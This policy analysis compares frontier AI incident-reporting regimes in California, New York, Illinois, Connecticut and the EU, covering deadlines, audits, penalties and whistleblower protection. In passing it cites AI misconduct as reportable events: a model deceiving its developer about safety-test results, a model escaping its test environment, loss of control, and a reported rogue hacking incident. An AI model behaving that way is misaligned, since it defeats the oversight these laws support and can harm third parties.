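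The act's whistleblower chapter has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It applies to all foundation models and includes the theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, because it covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not expand what their employer must report.

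Those employees may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. The law could therefore protect a safety engineer who tells the state about a theft of model weights that her company had no duty to report.

### When the deadline starts

The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it depends on how closely the developer monitors its models. The framework has to describe how the company identifies incidents, but the act sets no minimum level of monitoring. A company with poor monitoring could have fewer incidents to report than a more careful rival with the same problems.

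In August 2026, OpenAI called for an amendment that would close part of this gap, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

The trade groups objected to the 15-day limit because a company may not know all the facts by then. The act largely addresses this concern by requiring only a short first report, which the developer can amend later.

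If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the OES. The Assembly committee's staff explained that law enforcement can respond faster, and that the developer would still have 15 days to report to the OES.

However, the 24-hour rule applies only to a *critical safety incident* that poses such a risk, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. The committee's example was a developer that detects that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. Any responsible company would call the police, but the wording of SB 53 might not require it to. If nobody has released the weapon, there may be no injury and no harm from a catastrophic risk, and the model may have followed its user's instructions without deceiving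 its developer.

### What the state does with the reports

Developers submit reports through an online portal that is also open to the public. The portal is housed in Cal OES's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES does not have to review the public's reports, and the act does not say how staff should rank or investigate the reports they do review. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat how to triage incident information as one of the design choices California still faces. One member of their writing group has since joined Cal OES.

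Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also encourage companies to write more frankly, but nobody outside government can easily check whether the office acted on a warning.

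The public must instead rely mainly on an annual report. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The attorney general must produce a similar report on employees' warnings. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries.

Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few large frontier developers. If the office wrote that one company had lost control of a model and two people had been injured, readers could probably guess the company. If it gave only the number of incidents, other developers would not learn what caused them. The report is also less useful as a warning because an incident the office reviews in January might not appear in it for almost a year.

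No official count of the reports received so far seems to be public. The portal's page gives none, and the entry in the state's register of mandatory reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027 and shows no filing. If that report shows no incidents for 2026, it will be only weak evidence that the year was safe, because three of the four categories require harm and a year with many near misses could still have a count of zero.

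### The federal route

California's Office of Emergency Services may one day receive fewer incident reports because of a federal standard. SB 53 lets the office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident rules if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter and the document is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

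A developer that chose this route would declare its intention to the office, and would violate California law if it then failed to follow the federal standard. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against a company that had opted into it.

The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so a developer could report only to the federal government. The state would then have to rely on a federal agency to share what it learned. This is hypothetical for now, because no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026).

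SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence contract that forbade a company to disclose certain incidents might therefore override the company's duty to report them to the state. In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state regulation more generally with an executive order. Two months later, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to block state rules while passing no federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

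### Penalties

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, violating its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

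The trade groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, which the Legislature did not grant. For the largest companies, though, the damage a report could do to their reputation would probably matter far more than the fine.

In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. News accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single breach of SB 53. He also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits, the Associated Press reported, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

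### How the bill became narrower

California's first attempt, Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have given the state much more information and control. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

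Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and the attorney general could have requested unredacted safety records. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the rules on which models were covered. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first offence, and 30% for later ones.

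Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

SB 53 was the narrower successor, and it became narrower still in its last weeks. The Assembly committee's staff listed the changes made since the committee had first approved the bill by ten votes to none. Some of the most important were:

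| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not depend on actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Assessments of internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the OES |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
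| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Included | Removed |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |

The staff said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, more bluntly described the law as weakened by technology industry lobbying. The two accounts can both be true. The governor had vetoed the sponsor's previous bill, so the sponsor had good reason to compromise.

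The state probably lost the most information through the change to the incident categories. A higher fine would not have made a company report stolen weights if the law no longer required it to report the theft. The same staff analysis described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms and deal with them before they become catastrophes. After the amendments, only the deception category clearly served that purpose.

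Requiring harm before an incident must be reported has some merit, because an injury is easier to establish than a near miss and a small office might struggle with hundreds of ambiguous reports. But the legislators could have limited the number of reports in other ways, such as by requiring them for any theft of a frontier model's weights, which is a specific and presumably rare event. By September 2026, Wiener was arguing that Newsom should have signed the original bill, according to Pho.

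### The auditor laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. The laws regulate the people who carry out audits, but they do not require AI developers to obtain one as a condition of doing business in California, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

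AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably qualify, but a test of a model's hacking ability that the developer commissioned for its own purposes might not.

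To register with the state, auditors must describe their services, qualifications and procedures, but they don't have to provide information about the safety of any model. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

SB 813 sets criteria for auditors to gain a higher, voluntary status as independent verification organisations. The state will designate these organisations, but auditors can work without the designation. Developers have some incentive to hire an auditor because one of the laws lets an audit reduce their legal liability for harm caused by AI.

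CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explained that the laws aim to stop AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. Despite the headline, a company can still hire no auditor and remain the only evaluator. Companies that do hire an auditor choose and pay it. In October 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported.

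Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked for recommendations on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, having them check the companies' frameworks, and expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control of the kind seen in the Hugging Face attack. An expert panel responded in November with proposals that included cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours. These changes would need legislation. Shortly before legislators returned on 7 December, Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of the proposals had yet become law.

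## What do New York, Illinois and Connecticut do differently?

New York, Illinois and Connecticut all started from California's wording. New York and Illinois kept the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so a developer whose model weights are stolen still doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. Both states changed how quickly developers must report and which officials receive the reports, and Illinois added an outside auditor. Connecticut kept most of the definition of catastrophic risk and the protection for whistleblowers, but does not require reports to the state.

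### The stricter act New York first passed

New York's legislature first passed a much stricter act than the one that takes effect in January. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

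The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of a model, because the bill counted that as deployment unless it was for a purpose such as training, developing or evaluating that same model. On a plain reading, a company that used one model to write the code for its successor would have been deploying the first model, and would have had to judge whether that use was unreasonably dangerous.

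The first version would also have given the state far more information. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, even if nobody had been hurt. The term covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, unauthorised use of a model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The two offices could also have read a developer's safety protocol on request, with almost no redactions. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

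The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to comply.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the whole article with a new one that omits the ban. Her quoted objection was to the bill in general, and California's law has no such ban, so New York probably dropped it to follow California rather than because of a separate judgement about the ban.

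Hochul's objection applies fairly well to the ban, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk. In accident cases, courts routinely judge what is reasonable by asking what a careful driver or surgeon would have done. No comparable practice exists for releasing a model that might have a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic, and estimates of such risks can differ a hundredfold.

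The objection applies much less to the old incident definition. The theft of a model's weights is a specific event. A developer would have had to judge whether the theft showed an increased risk, but not whether that risk was acceptable. The legislature dropped both the ban and the wider reporting duty, though it could have kept the reporting duty without the ban.

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the original bill, tried in May 2026 to restore some of the provisions it had lost. One New York State Senate (2026) bill would make the state's regulator set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would revive the old test in another form, with the regulator deciding what it means in practice. A second New York State Senate (2026) bill would require a yearly outside check on whether each large developer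 follows its framework. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide covering events up to 17 November, does not list either proposal among the requirements.

### New York's deadline and its regulator

New York's final act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The act has no rule for choosing between these starting points if they fall on different days. If a company's engineers have good grounds for belief on Monday morning and its lawyers reach a formal conclusion on Friday morning, the report could be due on Thursday or the following Monday. Illinois avoids this problem by using only the reasonable belief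 test.

As in California, a developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must still send the state the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

The 72-hour reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of New York's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can write regulations to implement the act, a general power that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including requiring developers to report what happened after an incident and to send DIGIT their frameworks. For example, it might require a full technical account a month after the first short report.

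DIGIT's power to require reports of near misses is less clear. The legislature itself defined a critical safety incident, and a developer could argue in court that a regulator may not widen that definition by giving the extra events another name. DIGIT could answer that the act lets it seek any information that would help safety and transparency. If DIGIT won, New York would not need another law to close the largest gap it inherited from California.

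DIGIT may also send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to other governmental entities, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's equivalent clause does not mention the summaries. New York also has a stronger safeguard if it accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, because developers that choose the federal standard must send DIGIT copies of their incident reports at the same time as they send them to the federal government.

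Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement with their addresses, principal owners and contact people. They must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. The statements give DIGIT a list of the companies that owe it information, which makes a missing quarterly summary much easier to notice, but they contain nothing about model safety. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes toward DIGIT's costs.

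DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that don't.

The office is still new. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Other staff at the financial department were already working on the act, and Hochul promised to hire more. The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could give the regulator technical expertise it would struggle to hire itself. But the RAISE Act gives the centre no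 right to examine unreleased models, so it may have to rely on what developers agree to share.

In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that failed to report four incidents could owe up to $10 million, compared with $4 million in California. Under the bill New York first passed, the maximum for the same four incidents would have been $100 million.

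New York's act is weaker than California's in that it doesn't protect employees who warn the state. Anyone can report a suspected incident to DIGIT, but the act doesn't stop an employer from firing a safety engineer for doing so. General employment law may protect some employees.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Illinois also has a 24-hour rule, which is the same as in California and New York.

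Every report goes to the attorney general, who can sue a developer without waiting for another office to forward the evidence. This may also make companies more guarded about what they write. The required report is as short as California's, so a cautious company can disclose little.

The larger change in Illinois is a compulsory audit. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to carry it out every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York.

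To keep auditors independent, the Illinois General Assembly barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred payment that depends on the findings. It also required the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as with California's voluntary audits.

Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may protect its secrets by making auditors read documents on its premises and by restricting copying and note-taking. The auditors' report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the audit's methods, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign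 it.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Those offices can also request access to the report, but the act still permits redactions, including for trade secrets and cybersecurity. The state therefore has no clear right to read the full report. But the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to see some.

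The auditor must check compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and misleading statements, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15. On a plain reading, then, the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

The auditor might find a missing report anyway. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must check that the company follows it. Legislators may also have believed that the audit covers more than the text of section 10 suggests. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits of incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois act, a condition that makes little sense if the Illinois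 audit does not cover incident reporting.

Even a thorough audit would check only whether a company complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework let the company release a dangerous model after a weak test, the auditor could correctly report that the company had complied.

Illinois will also be slow to share what it learns, because its emergency agency's first annual report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2029, a year after New York's and two years after California's. If a developer reported an incident in January 2027, its competitors might wait almost two years to read the state's anonymised account. Illinois does not require developers to have a framework until 2028, but this delay should matter less because large developers already publish them under California's law.

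### Connecticut keeps the warnings inside the company

Connecticut's rules on catastrophic risk are all in Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a 74-page act that also covers companion chatbots, AI subscriptions and other subjects. The section does not require a frontier developer to register with the state or file anything with it, including incident reports and summaries of internal use. Nor does the developer have to publish anything about its models, as Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* points out. Of the four state laws, Connecticut's is the clearest case of a provision on catastrophic risk without a reporting regime.

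Like California's whistleblower chapter, the section mostly protects safety staff. By 1 January 2027, large developers must have a process for these employees to submit anonymous warnings about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. Officers and directors must receive quarterly reports, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

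Section 2 assumes that the company will investigate a warning, but it sets no standard for the investigation and does not require the company to remove a danger. A company could apparently comply by spending an afternoon on a warning, deciding to do nothing, and telling the employee so.

Connecticut's protection for employees is also oddly limited, because its definition of catastrophic risk omits evasion of control, which the other three states include. An engineer who fears that a model will escape its developer's control may therefore need to connect that fear to a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft to be protected.

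Section 2 also prohibits policies and contracts that allow retaliation, rather than retaliation itself. An employee whose manager punished them without relying on such a policy might have to depend on the state's older whistleblower statute. Section 2 also names no public office to which employees can take warnings about catastrophic risk, whereas Illinois lists the emergency agency, the attorney general and federal authorities.

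The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules, for a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. That is a thousandth of California's maximum and negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. The attorney general can also ask for a court order, which is a more serious threat because it stays in force while the company appeals. The order would enforce the rules on internal channels, staff notices and retaliation, but it could not stop an unsafe model, because section 2 does not prohibit one.

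Connecticut's approach has some advantages over California's deadline for incident reports. An employee can raise a danger before anyone is hurt, even if it doesn't fit one of California's four incident categories. The warning goes to people who can stop a project, and the state doesn't have to keep it secure.

The state, however, learns nothing from a warning that stays inside the company. If safety staff at five developers each warned their directors about the same weakness in a monitoring tool that all five use, each board would see one warning, and no official would know there were five. Unless an employee complained, the attorney general also could not tell a company that had received no warnings from one that had never set up a channel. Events that the company's staff missed would also go unreported.

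Connecticut may still learn something from other states. DIGIT can send reports to "other governmental entities," a term that seems broad enough to include Connecticut officials, although New York has no duty to share anything with them.

The table compares the four laws as they stood in December 2026. The penalties shown for California, New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers.

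| | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | In force since 1 October 2026; internal channels due by 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger for an incident report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | None |
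| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | None |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | None |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | None |
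| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | None; staff warnings go to the company's officers and directors |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1,000 per violation |

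## How does the European Union turn systemic risk into duties to report?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify an authority when they start building a frontier model, which none of the four American state laws does. It also requires developers to report serious incidents and lets the European Commission question them even when no incident has occurred. But the Act is vague about when an incident report is due and what it must contain, and most of that detail comes from a voluntary code.

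### From the compute threshold to the Commission

Article 52 gives a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market) at most two weeks to notify the Commission of a model that meets Article 51's threshold of 10^25 operations. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when the provider knows that it will. Providers normally know before the model meets the threshold, because they plan large training runs and reserve computing clusters well in advance. A company that has settled on a run of 3 × 10^25 operations should therefore notify the Commission before training ends.

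The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but only if it learns that the model exists.

Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This later deadline matters less as developers replace those models.

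Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack; and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Of the twenty, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

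### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its powers form a sequence, but it does not have to use them all.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include its source code.

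Article 93 allows the Commission to order a provider to comply with its duties, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties under the Act, and for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, or refusing access to a model. A company therefore risks a fine if it answers evasively, even if it has done nothing else wrong.

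The European Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. The Commission had held such dialogues for a year before those powers began. They probably get information from cooperative companies faster than formal proceedings would, but outsiders can see little of what the companies disclose or promise.

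### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", including "relevant information" and possible corrective measures, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. That text sets no fixed deadline, so a company that took a month to report a cyberattack could argue that it needed the time to investigate.

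Article 73 sets deadlines for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Freshfields, a law firm, describes a general limit of 15 days and a limit of two days for some urgent cases. The Act also allows ten days after a death. Oddly, these limits do not apply to the separate duty in Article 55, which covers systemic-risk models, the most capable in the world, and has no fixed deadline. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty.

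The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter sets the same reporting deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, and adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
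|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. If a power grid fails on 1 March and the developer traces the failure to its model on 20 March, the report is due on 22 March. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to create the duty, so a company cannot wait for proof. However, the Code doesn't explain whether suspicion counts as awareness, so a company and the AI Office could disagree about when the two days began.

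The deadlines depend on the kind of harm, not its size, so a company has ten days to report whether one person dies or a thousand do. The Code also has no equivalent of the American 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The deadlines are upper limits, and the Act still requires reports without undue delay, so a company that waited ten days while people were dying would probably break the law. But it would have to judge how quickly to report without a clear rule.

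The first report must contain much more than California's "short and plain statement". It must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe what the company has done or intends to do in response, and include any recommendations the company has for the authorities. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must send a final report that analyses the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed.

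An engineer could learn something from such a report. The main weakness is that companies have to supply the information only "to the best of their knowledge", so a developer that keeps poor records can file an uninformative report. To prevent this, the Code commits companies to track relevant information before anything goes wrong and to search police reports, the press and social media for incidents they may have missed.

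### Frameworks and model reports

Signatories also send the AI Office two kinds of document even when nothing has gone wrong. The first is a safety and security framework, similar to a frontier AI framework in California. The AI Office receives the full text within five business days of the company's final approval, whereas California's office receives only the version the developer publishes. The framework must set measurable tiers of risk for each main danger and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. If that estimate is accurate, it gives the regulator advance warning of a dangerous capability.

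The second is a model report, which is due by the time the company releases a model. It must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. It must also include the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more. Officials can therefore read some of the model's output instead of relying entirely on the company's summary.

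The company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. For its most capable models, it sends an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a better one in less than a month, or if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The AI Office can let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as the company sends the main reasons for its decision to release the model without delay.

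As in California, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. Under the Code, it has to justify that level and include a safety margin, but the Code contains no number comparable to the nuclear industry's estimates of how often core damage will occur. Signatories promise not to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model unless they have judged the risks acceptable.

### Companies outside the Code

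Meta publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it went far beyond the Act, ITPro reported. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The Commission says most of the relevant providers did too.

A company that stays out of the code of practice is still bound by Article 55. It must evaluate its models, limit their risks, secure them, and report serious incidents without undue delay. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that it must also still demonstrate compliance with the Act. It must do this by some other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. The Commission can also demand the same information from it and impose the same fines as it can with a company that signs.

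Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has not committed to detailed terms such as reporting a cyberattack within five days or sending an unredacted model report on the day of release. The Commission could still treat the Code's deadlines as a guide to what "undue delay" means, and a company that took much longer than signatories do would then need a good explanation. No court has yet decided whether the Commission may hold a company to the terms of a code it declined to sign.

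According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. The Code's own wording is weaker, warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that misses a Code deadline does not automatically break the law, because the Commission would have to show that the delay violated Article 55.

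### Does a serious incident require harm?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

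The threshold is far below California's definition of a catastrophic risk, because one death is enough. The definition also includes indirect causes, so a developer may have to report an attack in which a criminal used its model for only one step. But the harm must normally have already happened. Gomez and colleagues read all four categories as requiring actual harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

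The exception could matter a lot. If an AI agent copied patient files from a hospital's server, the copying might breach data protection law even if nobody misused the files, and that could be a serious incident without any injury or financial loss. But a developer would struggle to apply this category. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company would first have to list every relevant legal obligation, work out what breaches each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data.

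It is less clear whether signatories must report the theft of model weights. The Code's five-day deadline expressly covers such theft, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention it, and under the Code the Act's definitions prevail. On a narrow reading, signatories must report a theft only if it leads to one of the four harms, and the five-day deadline applies only to those thefts. On a broader reading, they have agreed to report the theft itself. They could reasonably regard it as serious harm to property, since the weights of a leading model are very expensive to produce.

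The broader reading makes better sense for signatories, because they accepted that the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, and a five-day deadline is of little use if the company must first wait until the theft harms someone. Only the property argument is available for Meta, which never signed the Code, because a voluntary code cannot enlarge a non-signatory's duty under the Act.

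Other precursors fall outside both texts. For example, a model might break out of its test environment, move around the developer's own network and then stop, without any harm, stolen weights or attack on anyone else. If a model deceived its developer about the results of a safety test, the company might have to report it in California, but the EU has no matching category.

Schwab and colleagues note that the EU, like California, has no duty to report near misses. That is true of incident reports, but a near miss can still require a company to revise its model report. Under the Code, a company must do this if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and the Code lists near misses among the possible grounds. The revised report goes to the AI Office within five business days of approval, so the Office might learn of a serious escape even if nobody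 was hurt. But the company decides whether the event undermined its case, and it has a "reasonable" time to finish the revision.

Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to report, even though the EU's definition of systemic risk covers it. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single one of those conversations need be a serious incident. The Code lets a company put several similar serious incidents into one report, which saves paperwork but does not help if no single event qualifies. By contrast, EU rules require banks to combine computer failures with the same root cause when deciding whether to report.

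### Models used inside the company

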